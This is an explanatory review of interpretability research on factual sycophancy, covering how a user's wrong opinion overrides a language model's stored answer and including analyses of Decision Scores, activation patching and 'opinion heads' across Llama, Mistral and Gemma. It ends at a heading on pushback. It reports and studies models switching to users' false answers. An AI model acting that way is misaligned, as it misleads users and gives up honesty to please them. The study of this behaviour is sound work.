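# How user opinions override a language model's stored knowledge, and what this implies for sycophancy

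## What sycophancy is and how researchers look inside a model

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they believe or want to hear, even when it is inaccurate. It includes flattery and agreement with false statements. Researchers can study it most precisely on questions of fact, because anyone can check whether the model gave the correct answer.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a science question whose correct answer is (D), Helium. When the prompt contains only the question and its four choices, the model answers (D). When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is Hydrogen, the model answers (B), even though the user has given no argument. Most research on sycophancy compares the first version, the plain prompt, with the second, the opinion prompt.

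Training is part of the usual explanation for sycophancy. Developers tune assistants toward responses that people rate highly, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, although the same data also rewarded truthfulness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. Researchers disagree about whether rewards for approval explain the switch from Helium to Hydrogen.

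### Why agreement is not enough

Factual sycophancy occurs when a user causes a model to give a false answer it would not otherwise have given, by endorsing that answer, or doubting the correct one, without evidence.

An answer is sycophantic only if the user's stated belief caused the model to change it, as when a model that correctly answers (D) to the plain prompt switches to (B) because the user proposes (B). If the user says "I believe the answer is (D)" and this model answers (D), they agree and both are right, but the answer hasn't changed. A weaker model might answer (B) even to the plain prompt because it has the science wrong. If it repeats (B) after a user proposes it, the answer is false and matches the user's belief, but the belief didn't cause it. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines sycophancy as an answer change that the stated belief causes,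 "rather than as agreement itself".

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue in *SWAY* that the ordinary definition of sycophancy is already causal: an answer is sycophantic if the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently had the user taken another stance. A single conversation therefore cannot establish sycophancy, however servile the answer looks. Researchers also need a run in which the user gives no opinion or takes the other side. Bhalla and Gligorić add that a model is behaving rationally when it revises its answer because of new evidence or a good argument. If the user had given real evidence against helium, switching to (B) would have been justified.

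Measured rates of sycophancy depend on how it is defined. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models questions from MMLU, a large collection of four-choice exam questions, and attached a wrong opinion to each. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. That count includes questions on which the model would have picked the same wrong option without the user's opinion, so even a model that guessed at random would score 25%.

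Chen and colleagues first screen their MMLU questions. The model must answer correctly in the plain prompt. It must also choose the correct text when the experimenters give Helium another letter, and again when they put another element's text in Helium's old position. These checks exclude questions that the model gets right only because it has a habit of answering (D). The remaining questions fairly test stored knowledge, meaning what the model's weights let it answer correctly when the prompt contains no opinion. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions overturned the answer on 32.8% of the questions that passed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Of the two studies' figures, only this one measures how often an opinion overrode stored knowledge. The studies used different questions and wording, so the gap between 63.7% and 32.8% does not measure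 the error in the looser count.

A user can also apply pressure without naming an alternative. Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of challenge, known as pushback, by replying to assistants' first answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even tentative opinions had an effect. When a user suggested a wrong answer but claimed to be unsure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Sharma and colleagues call how far a model should defer to a user "a nuanced question". The definition above does not settle it, and covers only changes toward falsehood for which the user gave no evidence.

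### From the prompt to a letter

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers. "Late layers" means roughly the second half, from about layer 16 onward in this model.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, and the running total at a given token position is called the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions, which Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write as follows, with h for the residual stream and LN for a step that rescales it:

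h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

The first addition comes from attention heads, which bring information from earlier token positions to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of these heads, 32 in each layer. The second addition comes from the MLP block, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately.

Chen and colleagues end every prompt with a half-finished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be a letter. The model computes that letter from the residual stream at the last position, the open bracket. The information that decides between Helium and Hydrogen must therefore reach this position, and only attention heads can carry it there, because MLP blocks don't move information between positions.

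After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by its unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the plain prompt produces a logit of 20 for (D) and 16 for (B), while the opinion prompt produces 17 for (D) and 19 for (B). (D)'s lead over (B) falls from 4 to −2.

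Hassani and colleagues call this movement the belief push. It is the lead of the user's option over its rival with the opinion present, minus the same lead with the opinion absent, which here gives 2 − (−4) = 6. This measure has the advantage of registering pressure that doesn't change the answer. If the lead of (D) had only shrunk from 4 to 1, the model would still have answered (D), but the belief push would have been 3.

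### Four tools and their blind spots

The **logit lens** applies the model's final output step early. Researchers take the last position's vector after, for example, the tenth layer, apply the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix, and get the logits the model would produce if it skipped the remaining 22 layers. Chen and colleagues keep only the four answer letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, so 0.25 for each letter means that no preference is readable yet. Repeating this at every layer produces one curve for (D) and another for (B), and shows the depth at which they separate.

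A flat reading at layer 10 could mean that the vector contains nothing relevant to the answer. It could also mean that the vector contains something relevant, such as a marker for the option the user prefers, in a form that the output step, and therefore the lens, cannot read. Even a strong early reading may not match the final answer, because later layers may overwrite the signal, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's top-ranked predictions in early layers as hard to trust. Restricting the reading to four letters excludes the rest of the vocabulary, but the lens could still be biased among those letters.

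Researchers detect signals in other forms with a **linear probe**, a simple classifier trained to read a property from internal vectors. They collect vectors from many questions, label each with that property (here the letter of the correct answer), then train the classifier on some questions and test it on others. Chen and colleagues probe what individual attention heads write to the last position. They compare the probe's accuracy with that of probes trained on shuffled labels, because the four letters are not equally common and a probe could beat 25% by favouring the most common one.

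If a probe recovers the correct letter, (D), from a run in which the model answers (B), then that letter is decodable at the point in the network where the probe was applied. It may still not affect the answer, because later layers don't necessarily use the information a classifier can find. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about inferring that a model uses information just because it is present. Researchers who rely on probes alone can too easily conclude that the model still has the right answer.

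To learn whether a vector matters, researchers have to change it. In **activation patching** they run the plain prompt and save the last position's vector at some layer. They then run the opinion prompt, overwrite the vector at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Chen and colleagues score the result by how much of the original lead returns:

recovery = (lead after patching − lead in opinion run) / (lead in plain run − lead in opinion run)

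With the logits above, (D)'s lead is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run. If patching raises the lead to 1, recovery is 3/6, or one half. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the lead, and 1 means it fully restored the lead to its value in the plain run.

The score depends heavily on where the patch goes. After the last layer, the logits depend only on this vector, so overwriting it there is guaranteed to restore (D). At a very early layer, the patch may fail because attention heads in later layers can still copy the opinion from the user's sentence back into the vector. The informative result is therefore the depth at which patching begins to work.

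What a patch tests also depends on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a vector from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the behaviour to be explained is the correct answer, the plain run is the clean one, so copying a plain vector into an opinion run tests sufficiency. Hassani and colleagues want to explain the shift toward the user, so for them the same operation tests necessity. Comparing papers therefore requires checking which behaviour the labels refer to.

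A patch also carries over everything that differs between the two runs, including the letter the model is about to produce. To control for this, Chen and colleagues add a third run that contains no opinion and swaps the letters for Helium and Hydrogen, leaving their text in place. The output again moves from (D) to (B), but now because (B) is the correct answer. If patching a component affects the output in both comparisons, the component probably helps to select answers in general. If it does so only when the user has stated a belief, the component may carry that belief.

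Patching is the strongest of these tests for causes, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a component plays no role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main difficulties: the saved vector may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, and the behaviour may depend on many directions at once. When circuits are redundant, patching one can change nothing even though that circuit normally contributes. The text recommends combining patching with ablation, which removes a component's output altogether, and with control patches of unrelated states.

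A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to shift a model's behaviour. They usually compute it by taking the mean of the vectors from examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the mean of those from examples that don't. Vennemeyer and colleagues add the resulting direction w to the residual stream h at a chosen layer, so that h_new = h + αw. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

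What the direction represents depends on the examples. A widely used method, contrastive activation addition, keeps the opinion in every prompt and compares copies that end in the user's answer with copies that end in the other one. Hassani and colleagues object that such a contrast may mix sycophancy with the identity of the answer, (B) against (D). They hold the answer fixed and compare prompts with and without the stated belief. Even with a clean contrast, a successful push establishes that the direction can move the answer. It does not establish that the unaltered model uses that direction when it gives way to a user, and a fixed push also alters runs in which there was no sycophancy to correct. (Sparse autoencoders, which break internal vectors into many candidate directions, offer another way to find something to push on.)

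All four tools require access to a model's internal vectors, which outsiders can get only from open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published. Bhalla and Gligorić could measure sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude models because their score uses only outputs, but they could not have used patching on those models. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and state that the mechanisms remain untested at larger scale. Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated part of their geometric analysis on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but their published steering replications used smaller models.

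## The shift toward the user's answer in late layers

Researchers traced conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge before they applied the same tools to sycophancy. In the two closest precursors, both from 2023, they put something false in the prompt and looked for the layers or attention heads through which it affected the answer, but neither study involved a user's opinion.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, showed models a series of examples with wrong labels, such as a vegetable labelled "sport", and then asked them to classify a new item. They used the logit lens to read an answer from every layer. Up to a certain depth, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were labelled correctly or incorrectly, and then the two diverged sharply. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on almost every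 dataset. Beyond that point, accuracy fell when the labels were wrong, so stopping the model early gave better answers than running every layer. Late attention heads that copied the false labels caused some of this drop. Disabling five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples on average.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. In Pythia-1.4B they found one attention head that promoted the memorised city and another that promoted the city in the prompt. When they reversed and slightly weakened the output of the memory head, the share of answers repeating the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The adjustment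 failed on a broader set of facts, and the head mostly promoted geographical words, so it was not a general switch between memory and context.

Wang and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to user opinions. They released their study in August 2025, and the AAAI conference version appeared in March 2026.

### Seven models and a wrong opinion

The study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-6.9B on MMLU questions from 57 subjects. The opinion prompt opened with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a randomly chosen wrong option. The question followed, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The agreement rate averaged 63.7% and ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

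Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model chose a wrong option that the user had not proposed. When users described their expertise, Pythia did this on 28 to 33% of questions and Llama on about 10%. Pythia probably knew few of the answers, so its agreement rate is weak evidence about opinions overriding stored knowledge. Llama and Qwen, whose layers the study examines most closely, are better suited to that question.

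Putting the opinion before the question probably lowered the sycophancy rates. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised sycophancy in all five models it tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. The order also affects the internal comparison, because attention heads can read only earlier positions. When the opinion comes first, the model processes every word of the question with the opinion already available. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, put their hints after the question to avoid this.

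In further tests, Wang and colleagues added a description of the person who held the opinion. They had GPT-4o write role names and short descriptions for beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, and combined them at random with the subject of the question. A user might be a rookie in professional psychology or an expert in abstract algebra. In the first-person version, users described themselves and said what they believed. The third-person version gave the same description and belief to somebody else. The appendix lists how often each model then chose the proposed wrong answer:

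| Model | "I", beginner | "I", intermediate | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", intermediate | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 38.5% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 47.5% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 37.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9% | 74.3% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 56.0% | 60.6% |
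| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 61.3% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 39.5% | 42.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 70.6% |

In the main text, the effect of first-person expertise is at most 4.4% in any model. The appendix figures are slightly higher, with a spread of 4.5 points in Qwen and 7.2 in Pythia. The conclusion that claims of expertise had little effect still seems fair, because the differences are mostly small and vary in direction between models. Llama agreed a little more with beginners than with experts, while Pythia did the opposite.

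In the third-person columns, by contrast, all four instruction-tuned models (those with "Instruct" in their names) agreed more with an advanced speaker than with a beginner, and in Llama and Qwen the difference exceeds ten points. The other three models show little change or a decline. Wang and colleagues conclude that opinion, not authority, drives sycophancy, but only their first-person results support this. Joswin and colleagues, whose hints also come from a third party, likewise found that a more senior source had a stronger effect.

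First-person wording raised agreement in every model at every level. Wang and colleagues report an average increase of 13.6%, although the 21 pairs in their appendix average about 16 percentage points. They suggest that "I believe" works as a direct personal appeal, while "they believe" is a detached report that lets the model rely more on its own knowledge.

Rewording the prompt from first to third person changes who holds the belief as well as the pronoun. The user endorses the wrong answer in the first-person prompt, but in the third-person prompt a stranger endorses it and the user takes no position. The gap could therefore come from the grammar or from the user holding the belief. A prompt that described the user's own belief in the third person would help separate these explanations. The result does show that these models give a user's belief more weight than a stranger's, at least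 when the prompts are worded this way.

### The Decision Score

To find the depth at which the model's preference changes, Wang and colleagues apply the logit lens at each layer and keep the logits of the four answer letters. They then rescale the four values to run from 0 to 1. For an option x with logit l_x,

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

where l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁹) that prevents division by zero. They call the result the Decision Score. The leading option always scores almost exactly 1 and the last option scores 0.

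Take the helium question again, where (D) is correct and the user has proposed (B). Suppose the four logits at a late layer are 11, 19, 13 and 17. They span 8 points, so (D) scores (17 − 11)/8 = 0.75. Now suppose that at an early layer the logits are 2.011, 2.019, 2.013 and 2.017. They span only 0.008, but (D) again scores 0.006/0.008 = 0.75. Converting each set of logits into probabilities over the four letters shows how different the two layers are:

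| Option | Late logit | Late probability | Early logit | Early probability | Decision Score in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.0003 | 2.011 | 0.2490 | 0 |
| B (user's) | 19 | 0.8786 | 2.019 | 0.2510 | 1 |
| C | 13 | 0.0022 | 2.013 | 0.2495 | 0.25 |
| D (correct) | 17 | 0.1189 | 2.017 | 0.2505 | 0.75 |

The model strongly favours hydrogen at the late layer but has almost no preference at the early layer. The Decision Score is the same at both layers because it keeps the order and relative spacing of the options but discards the absolute size of the gaps.

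Wang and colleagues plot the average scores of the correct answer and the user's answer, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curves are similar in layers 1 to 10, and neither answer has a clear advantage. They separate at around layers 16 to 19, where the scores begin to favor the correct answer without the opinion and the user's answer with it. By about layer 19, which they call the turning point, the user's answer dominates when the prompt includes the opinion. In Qwen, the shift comes at about layer 22.

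The rescaling is less of a problem here than the example might suggest. On a single question, one letter scores 1 at an early layer even if its lead is meaningless. But if that letter is unrelated to the truth or the user's opinion, these leads cancel out across many questions. The flat early curves are therefore decent evidence that the lens shows no consistent preference in those layers. The later curves cannot show how large the preference has become, because a score near 1 could reflect either a slight lead or an overwhelming one.

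Chen and colleagues track probabilities over the four answer letters, which also show the size of the lead. Their curves for the same Llama model stay near 0.25 in the early layers and separate after layer 16, so the late shift appears under both measures. The shift marks where a preference becomes readable, but the opinion can begin to matter earlier. In their patching experiments, the opinion already affected the last position from about layer 12.

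### Did the correct answer ever lead?

Under the opinion prompt, the correct answer's average score never develops a strong lead. Wang and colleagues infer that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from forming. Their curves fit this explanation better than their other description of sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge, which suggests that the model first settles on the correct answer and then abandons it.

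In the false-label experiments, by contrast, the late layers did undo better answers. When the prompt contained wrong labels, Halawi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 37.4% for the full GPT-J model and 47.7% with the layers after layer 16 removed. The Llama curves don't suggest a similar gain from stopping early. If helium isn't ahead by layer 16, removing the later layers won't put it ahead.

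This reading is uncertain because the curves average over many questions, including some that Llama could not answer in the plain prompt and others on which it resisted the user. The correct answer might lead briefly at different depths on some questions without visibly raising the average. Settling this would require separate curves for the questions on which the user's opinion changed Llama's answer from the correct one to the user's. Even then, the vector could contain the correct answer in a form the lens cannot read.

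### One shift or two

Wang and colleagues propose that sycophancy emerges in two stages. First the output preference moves toward the user's answer. Then a deeper change in the model's representations consolidates it. The evidence for the second stage comes from Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

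The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. P is the distribution from the plain run and Q is the distribution from the opinion run, both read through the logit lens at the same layer. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and becomes large when outcomes that are likely under P are very unlikely under Q.

In the study, KL divergence stays close to zero through the early and middle layers and rises sharply only near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it peaks around layer 23, about four layers after the turning point in the Decision Score. In Qwen the peak is at layer 27 and the turning point is at layer 22. The two-stage account is based on this delay between the turning point and the peak.

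A single preference that grows stronger with depth would produce a similar delay. Suppose there are only two options, and at one layer (D) leads by 0.4 logits in the plain run and (B) leads by 0.4 in the opinion run. The probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, with the order reversed between the runs, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. A few layers later, both leads have grown to 4 logits, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the KL divergence is about 3.9. The Decision Scores are the same at both layers, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The Decision Score therefore changes as soon as the order reverses, while the KL divergence rises mainly later, as the leads become large.

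KL divergence is also problematic as evidence about deeper representations. Wang and colleagues at one point describe P and Q as distributions of hidden-state activations, but the procedure they report calculates them from the lens's output probabilities. Both of their measures therefore depend on the same final output step, and neither would detect a change in the hidden-state vectors that has not yet affected those probabilities.

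The Qwen models complicate the account further because their plain and opinion distributions move back together in the final layers, whereas those of the Llama models stay apart. Wang and colleagues reply that by then the relative probabilities of the answer options already reflect the sycophantic preference. That may be correct, but it makes a large, lasting divergence look less like a general second stage of sycophancy. The late preference shift is well supported, but the evidence for a separate stage after it is much weaker.

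### A patch at the last layer

Wang and colleagues next used activation patching to test whether the changes in late layers cause the sycophantic answer. They copied a vector from the plain run into the opinion run, then did the reverse. The first patch reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36%. The second made the model choose the wrong answer on 47% of questions, even though the prompt contained no opinion. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

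They patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer. Overwriting the vector after that layer will always reproduce the other run's output, whichever run is patched into the other and whether the opinion took effect at layer 5, 19 or 31.

The reported figures look much like what would happen if each patch simply replaced one prompt's output with the other's. Llama agreed with first-person users on 46 to 49% of questions in the expertise tests, so the induced rate of 47% is about what the opinion prompt normally produces. If the 36% reduction means percentage points, the first patch lowered that rate to about 11%. A model that answers two thirds of the questions correctly, and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, would also pick the proposed letter 11% of the time with no opinion present. This rough calculation leaves little for a particular late-layer mechanism to explain.

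The patch may have replaced the vector entering layer 32 rather than the one leaving it. The last layer's attention heads could then have attended to the opinion again, so the result would not be strictly guaranteed. But only that layer could have reversed the effect, and the experiment would still not show where the shift originates.

Wang and colleagues say they patched the layer where KL divergence is highest, which they give as layer 32 for Llama, but they earlier describe the peak as being around layer 23. The AAAI version contains both numbers, omits the patching figure and refers readers to the extended version for the appendix. Most likely, the steep rise starts at layer 23 and reaches its highest point at layer 32. In the tests with expertise claims, Llama's divergence stayed negligible until about layer 24 and reached its maximum in the final layer.

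A patch at layer 23 would have been a stronger test, because nine later layers could still have changed the result. Repeating the patch at every layer would have been even better.

### Whether the models represent expertise

Wang and colleagues argue that first-person expertise has a weak effect because models do not encode it internally. They collected Llama's vectors at layer 32 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. When plotted along the first two directions, prompts with a bare opinion formed one cluster, while the beginner, intermediate and advanced prompts overlapped in another.

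Wang and colleagues measured this pattern with the cosine similarity between the groups' centres (centroids). A cosine of 1 means that two centroids lie in the same direction from the origin, 0 that their directions are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The three expertise levels had cosines of 0.903 to 0.997 with one another, while the bare opinion had cosines of −0.955 to −0.998 with them. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats an opinion as distinct but does not meaningfully separate levels of expertise.

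Subtracting the average can produce these cosines by itself. For example, four equally large groups could lie on a line, with the bare opinion at 100 and the expertise levels at 109, 110 and 111. Measured from zero, all four lie in the same direction, so every cosine is 1. Their average is 107.5, and subtracting it puts the bare opinion at −7.5 and the expertise levels at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The bare opinion now has a cosine of −1 with each expertise level, while the levels still have cosines of 1 with one another. If the vectors in each group stay within 0.1 of their centre, the three levels can also be told apart perfectly, which the cosines don't show.

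The same thing happens in two dimensions. When the groups are equally large, their centroids add up to zero after the average is subtracted, so if three point in roughly the same direction, the fourth must point the other way. The published cosines fit this pattern closely. They correspond to angles of about 21 degrees between the beginner and intermediate centroids, 4 degrees between intermediate and advanced, and 25 degrees between beginner and advanced, which add up as they would for directions in a plane. The direction opposite the bare opinion falls between beginner and advanced, as the zero sum requires.

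The bare opinion may also be far from the other prompts because every expertise prompt contains a role and a description that it lacks, and the strongest direction in the PCA may reflect this extra text. The behavioural results support this explanation. Average agreement was 63.7% with a bare opinion and between 61 and 63% with the three first-person expertise levels. If the bare opinion's position in the plot triggered sycophancy, prompts on the opposite side should trigger it much less often.

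Wang and colleagues use the same method to argue that the model represents first-person and third-person prompts in nearly orthogonal directions, citing a cosine of −0.04 between first-person and third-person experts. That value also depends on which other groups are in the plot, because adding or removing a group moves the average from which the angles are measured. It therefore does not establish that the original vectors are at right angles.

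The last layer is a poor place to look for expertise. The vector there is used only to determine the next token, and a description of the user that mattered earlier may no longer be easy to find. A linear probe trained to recognise the stated level of expertise at each layer would be a more direct test. The third-person results already count against the claim that expertise has no effect on models. Llama's agreement rose from 23.9% to 35.3% when the prompt described an expert instead of a beginner, which could not have happened unless the description had affected its internal vectors.

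## How the opinion enters before the answer is chosen

In a study released in September 2026, Chen and colleagues patched the last position layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, then repeated the series in a comparison run with no stated opinion. Patching only the final layer could not show where a user's opinion takes effect, because by that depth the vector already contains the finished answer. They report that in all three models, the opinion reaches the last position several layers before an answer becomes readable there.

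### Three runs of one question

Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 MMLU questions from 15 subjects in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. They left out subjects that mainly require calculation, since models probably calculate answers differently from how they recall facts. After checking for stored knowledge, they kept only the questions on which at least one wrong opinion made the model prefer the user's option. If several did, they used the one with the strongest effect. The model therefore starts with 100% accuracy in the plain run and 100% sycophancy in the opinion run. This design suits the study of how an opinion changes the model's answer, but it leaves out the questions on which no wrong opinion did so.

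Each question has three versions: the plain prompt, the opinion prompt (the study's "deceptive run"), and the label-swapped control, which contains no opinion but has Helium as option (B).

The output changes from (D) to (B) in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run, but only the opinion run also has to carry information about a user's belief. If a patch restores (D) in the opinion run and has no effect in the label-swapped run, it has probably removed some of that information.

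The score is the recovery formula from the discussion of activation patching, which Chen and colleagues call the normalised logit difference. In the example given there, (D) led by 4 logits in the plain run, and a patch that turned its deficit of 2 in the opinion run into a lead of 1 scored one half. Suppose that this patch was at layer 14, and that (D) trails by 4 in the label-swapped run both before and after the same patch:

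label-swapped run: (−4 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0/8 = 0

With these invented numbers, replacing the vector at layer 14 undoes half of the opinion's effect, although the vector does not yet determine which letter goes with the correct text.

### The opinion arrives first

In Llama, the label-swapped score stays near zero through layer 16 and jumps at layer 17. The score in the opinion run begins to rise earlier, around layer 12. The logit lens also shows a jump at layer 17 in the plain run, where the probability of the correct letter rises from 0.23 at layer 16, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance, to more than 0.4.

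Chen and colleagues conclude that two separate steps happen at the last position. In opinion registration, attention heads write the user's opinion into the residual stream in a form that the output step cannot decode. Later heads then add a candidate answer that the output step can decode, which is called answer retrieval.

They place the boundary between the steps at the last layer where the median label-swapped score is below 0.1. This is layer 16 in Llama, layer 17 in Mistral and layer 27 in Gemma, which has 42 layers. The exact cutoff matters little, because any value between 0.050 and 0.131 would have picked the same layers, and the median climbs above 0.66 within two layers of the boundary in every model.

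This revises the late-layer account of Wang and colleagues. The shift they saw in Llama at around layers 16 to 19 is real, but it happens when retrieval produces the user's answer. The information that causes the shift has already been in the vector for several layers. This also explains why the correct answer never built up a strong lead in their opinion-prompt curves. The opinion is in place before retrieval starts, so late layers have no earlier choice of helium to undo at the last position.

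Layer 12 is an approximate starting point. The patch begins to work there, but the opinion may first appear at a shallower layer, because later heads can write it in again after an earlier patch.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar gap between internal signals and visible output when comparing three modes of sycophancy. Linear probes could identify the mode perfectly at layer 18, but removing that information there barely affected the output. Removing it at layer 22 for one mode, and layer 26 for another, disrupted the output 80 times as much. The logit lens showed almost no difference between the three modes until about layer 23.

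### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

To find out which components write the opinion, Chen and colleagues patched the output of each attention head. From layer 17 onward in Llama, largely the same heads mattered in the opinion run and the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26. Some early heads had a clear effect when the user had stated an opinion but almost none when only the letters had changed places. They call these "opinion heads" and the late group "answer retrieval heads".

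Probes support the distinction between opinion heads, which carry what the user said, and answer retrieval heads, which carry whichever answer the model is about to give. A probe can read the letter the user proposed from the output of opinion heads in the opinion run, but it cannot read the correct letter well from these heads in either run. A probe on answer retrieval heads reads the correct letter in the plain run and the user's letter in the opinion run.

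Chen and colleagues then tested how much sycophancy depends on the opinion heads, both by patching them from the plain run and by ablating them, which means setting their output to zero. The captions of their supplementary figures give these values:

| Model | Opinion heads patched together | Sycophancy rate after patching (100% before) | Largest accuracy gain in opinion run from ablating one head | Largest accuracy loss in plain run from ablating one head |
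|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

In Llama, four of the 1,024 heads account for most of the effect. The signal is spread over more heads in the other two models, and in Gemma it took patching twenty heads to lower the rate to 13.1%.

Patching replaces only the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion, because the plain and opinion runs differ only in the stated opinion. Ablation also removes anything else the head does, which explains why it lowers plain accuracy somewhat. When Chen and colleagues ablated several heads in turn, they started with those whose individual removal gave the best combined accuracy across the two runs. Ablating a small set removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and reduced plain accuracy only slightly.

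That curve may be a little optimistic, because they don't describe a separate set of questions for checking the order of the heads. They also ablated the heads only when the user was wrong. If the same heads carry correct opinions, ablating those heads would also make the model miss good hints.

### A pointer to the answer

The logit lens cannot decode what opinion heads write, and there are two possible explanations. A head might write a pointer, such as "the option the user named", which later layers use to find the option in the prompt. Or it might write hydrogen itself, in a format that later layers convert.

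Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish between these accounts using TriviaQA, a set of free-form trivia questions. They took a head's output from one question, inserted it into an unrelated question, and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more probable. A representation of the answer should still have an effect there, but a pointer should not, because the answer it refers to is missing from the new context. Outputs from answer retrieval heads raised the probability substantially, while those from opinion heads had about one fifth of that effect. They conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference to the user's preferred answer.

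The test favours the reading that an opinion head acts as a pointer, but doesn't settle it. A head that wrote "hydrogen" would also look like a pointer if later heads used this only to search the prompt for a matching option, because in an unrelated question the search would find no match.

### Other ways of stating an opinion

Chen and colleagues tested whether opinion heads only copy a letter, in which case studying them would explain little about how models handle opinions. They changed the format three times and compared the effect of each early head in Llama with its effect in the original test.

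They first removed the letters. For each TriviaQA question, they took a plausible wrong answer from the model's runner-up answers and had the user endorse it. The head effects correlated at 0.85 with the original effects, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same.

In a two-turn dialogue, the model first answered correctly, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." The correlation was 0.73, again with 8 of the top ten in common. This comparison is less clean than the others because the patch came from the end of the first turn, before the model answered, so the two prompts differed in the whole exchange as well as in the opinion.

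In the last variation, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its content words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The correlation was 0.86, with the same overlap of 8 in 10. Both this format and the two-turn dialogue produced more sycophancy than the original format in every model, so an opinion's effect clearly doesn't depend on a shared letter.

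Seven heads in Llama met both criteria for induction heads, a common type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. None of the ten opinion heads were among them.

### Pushback that names no alternative

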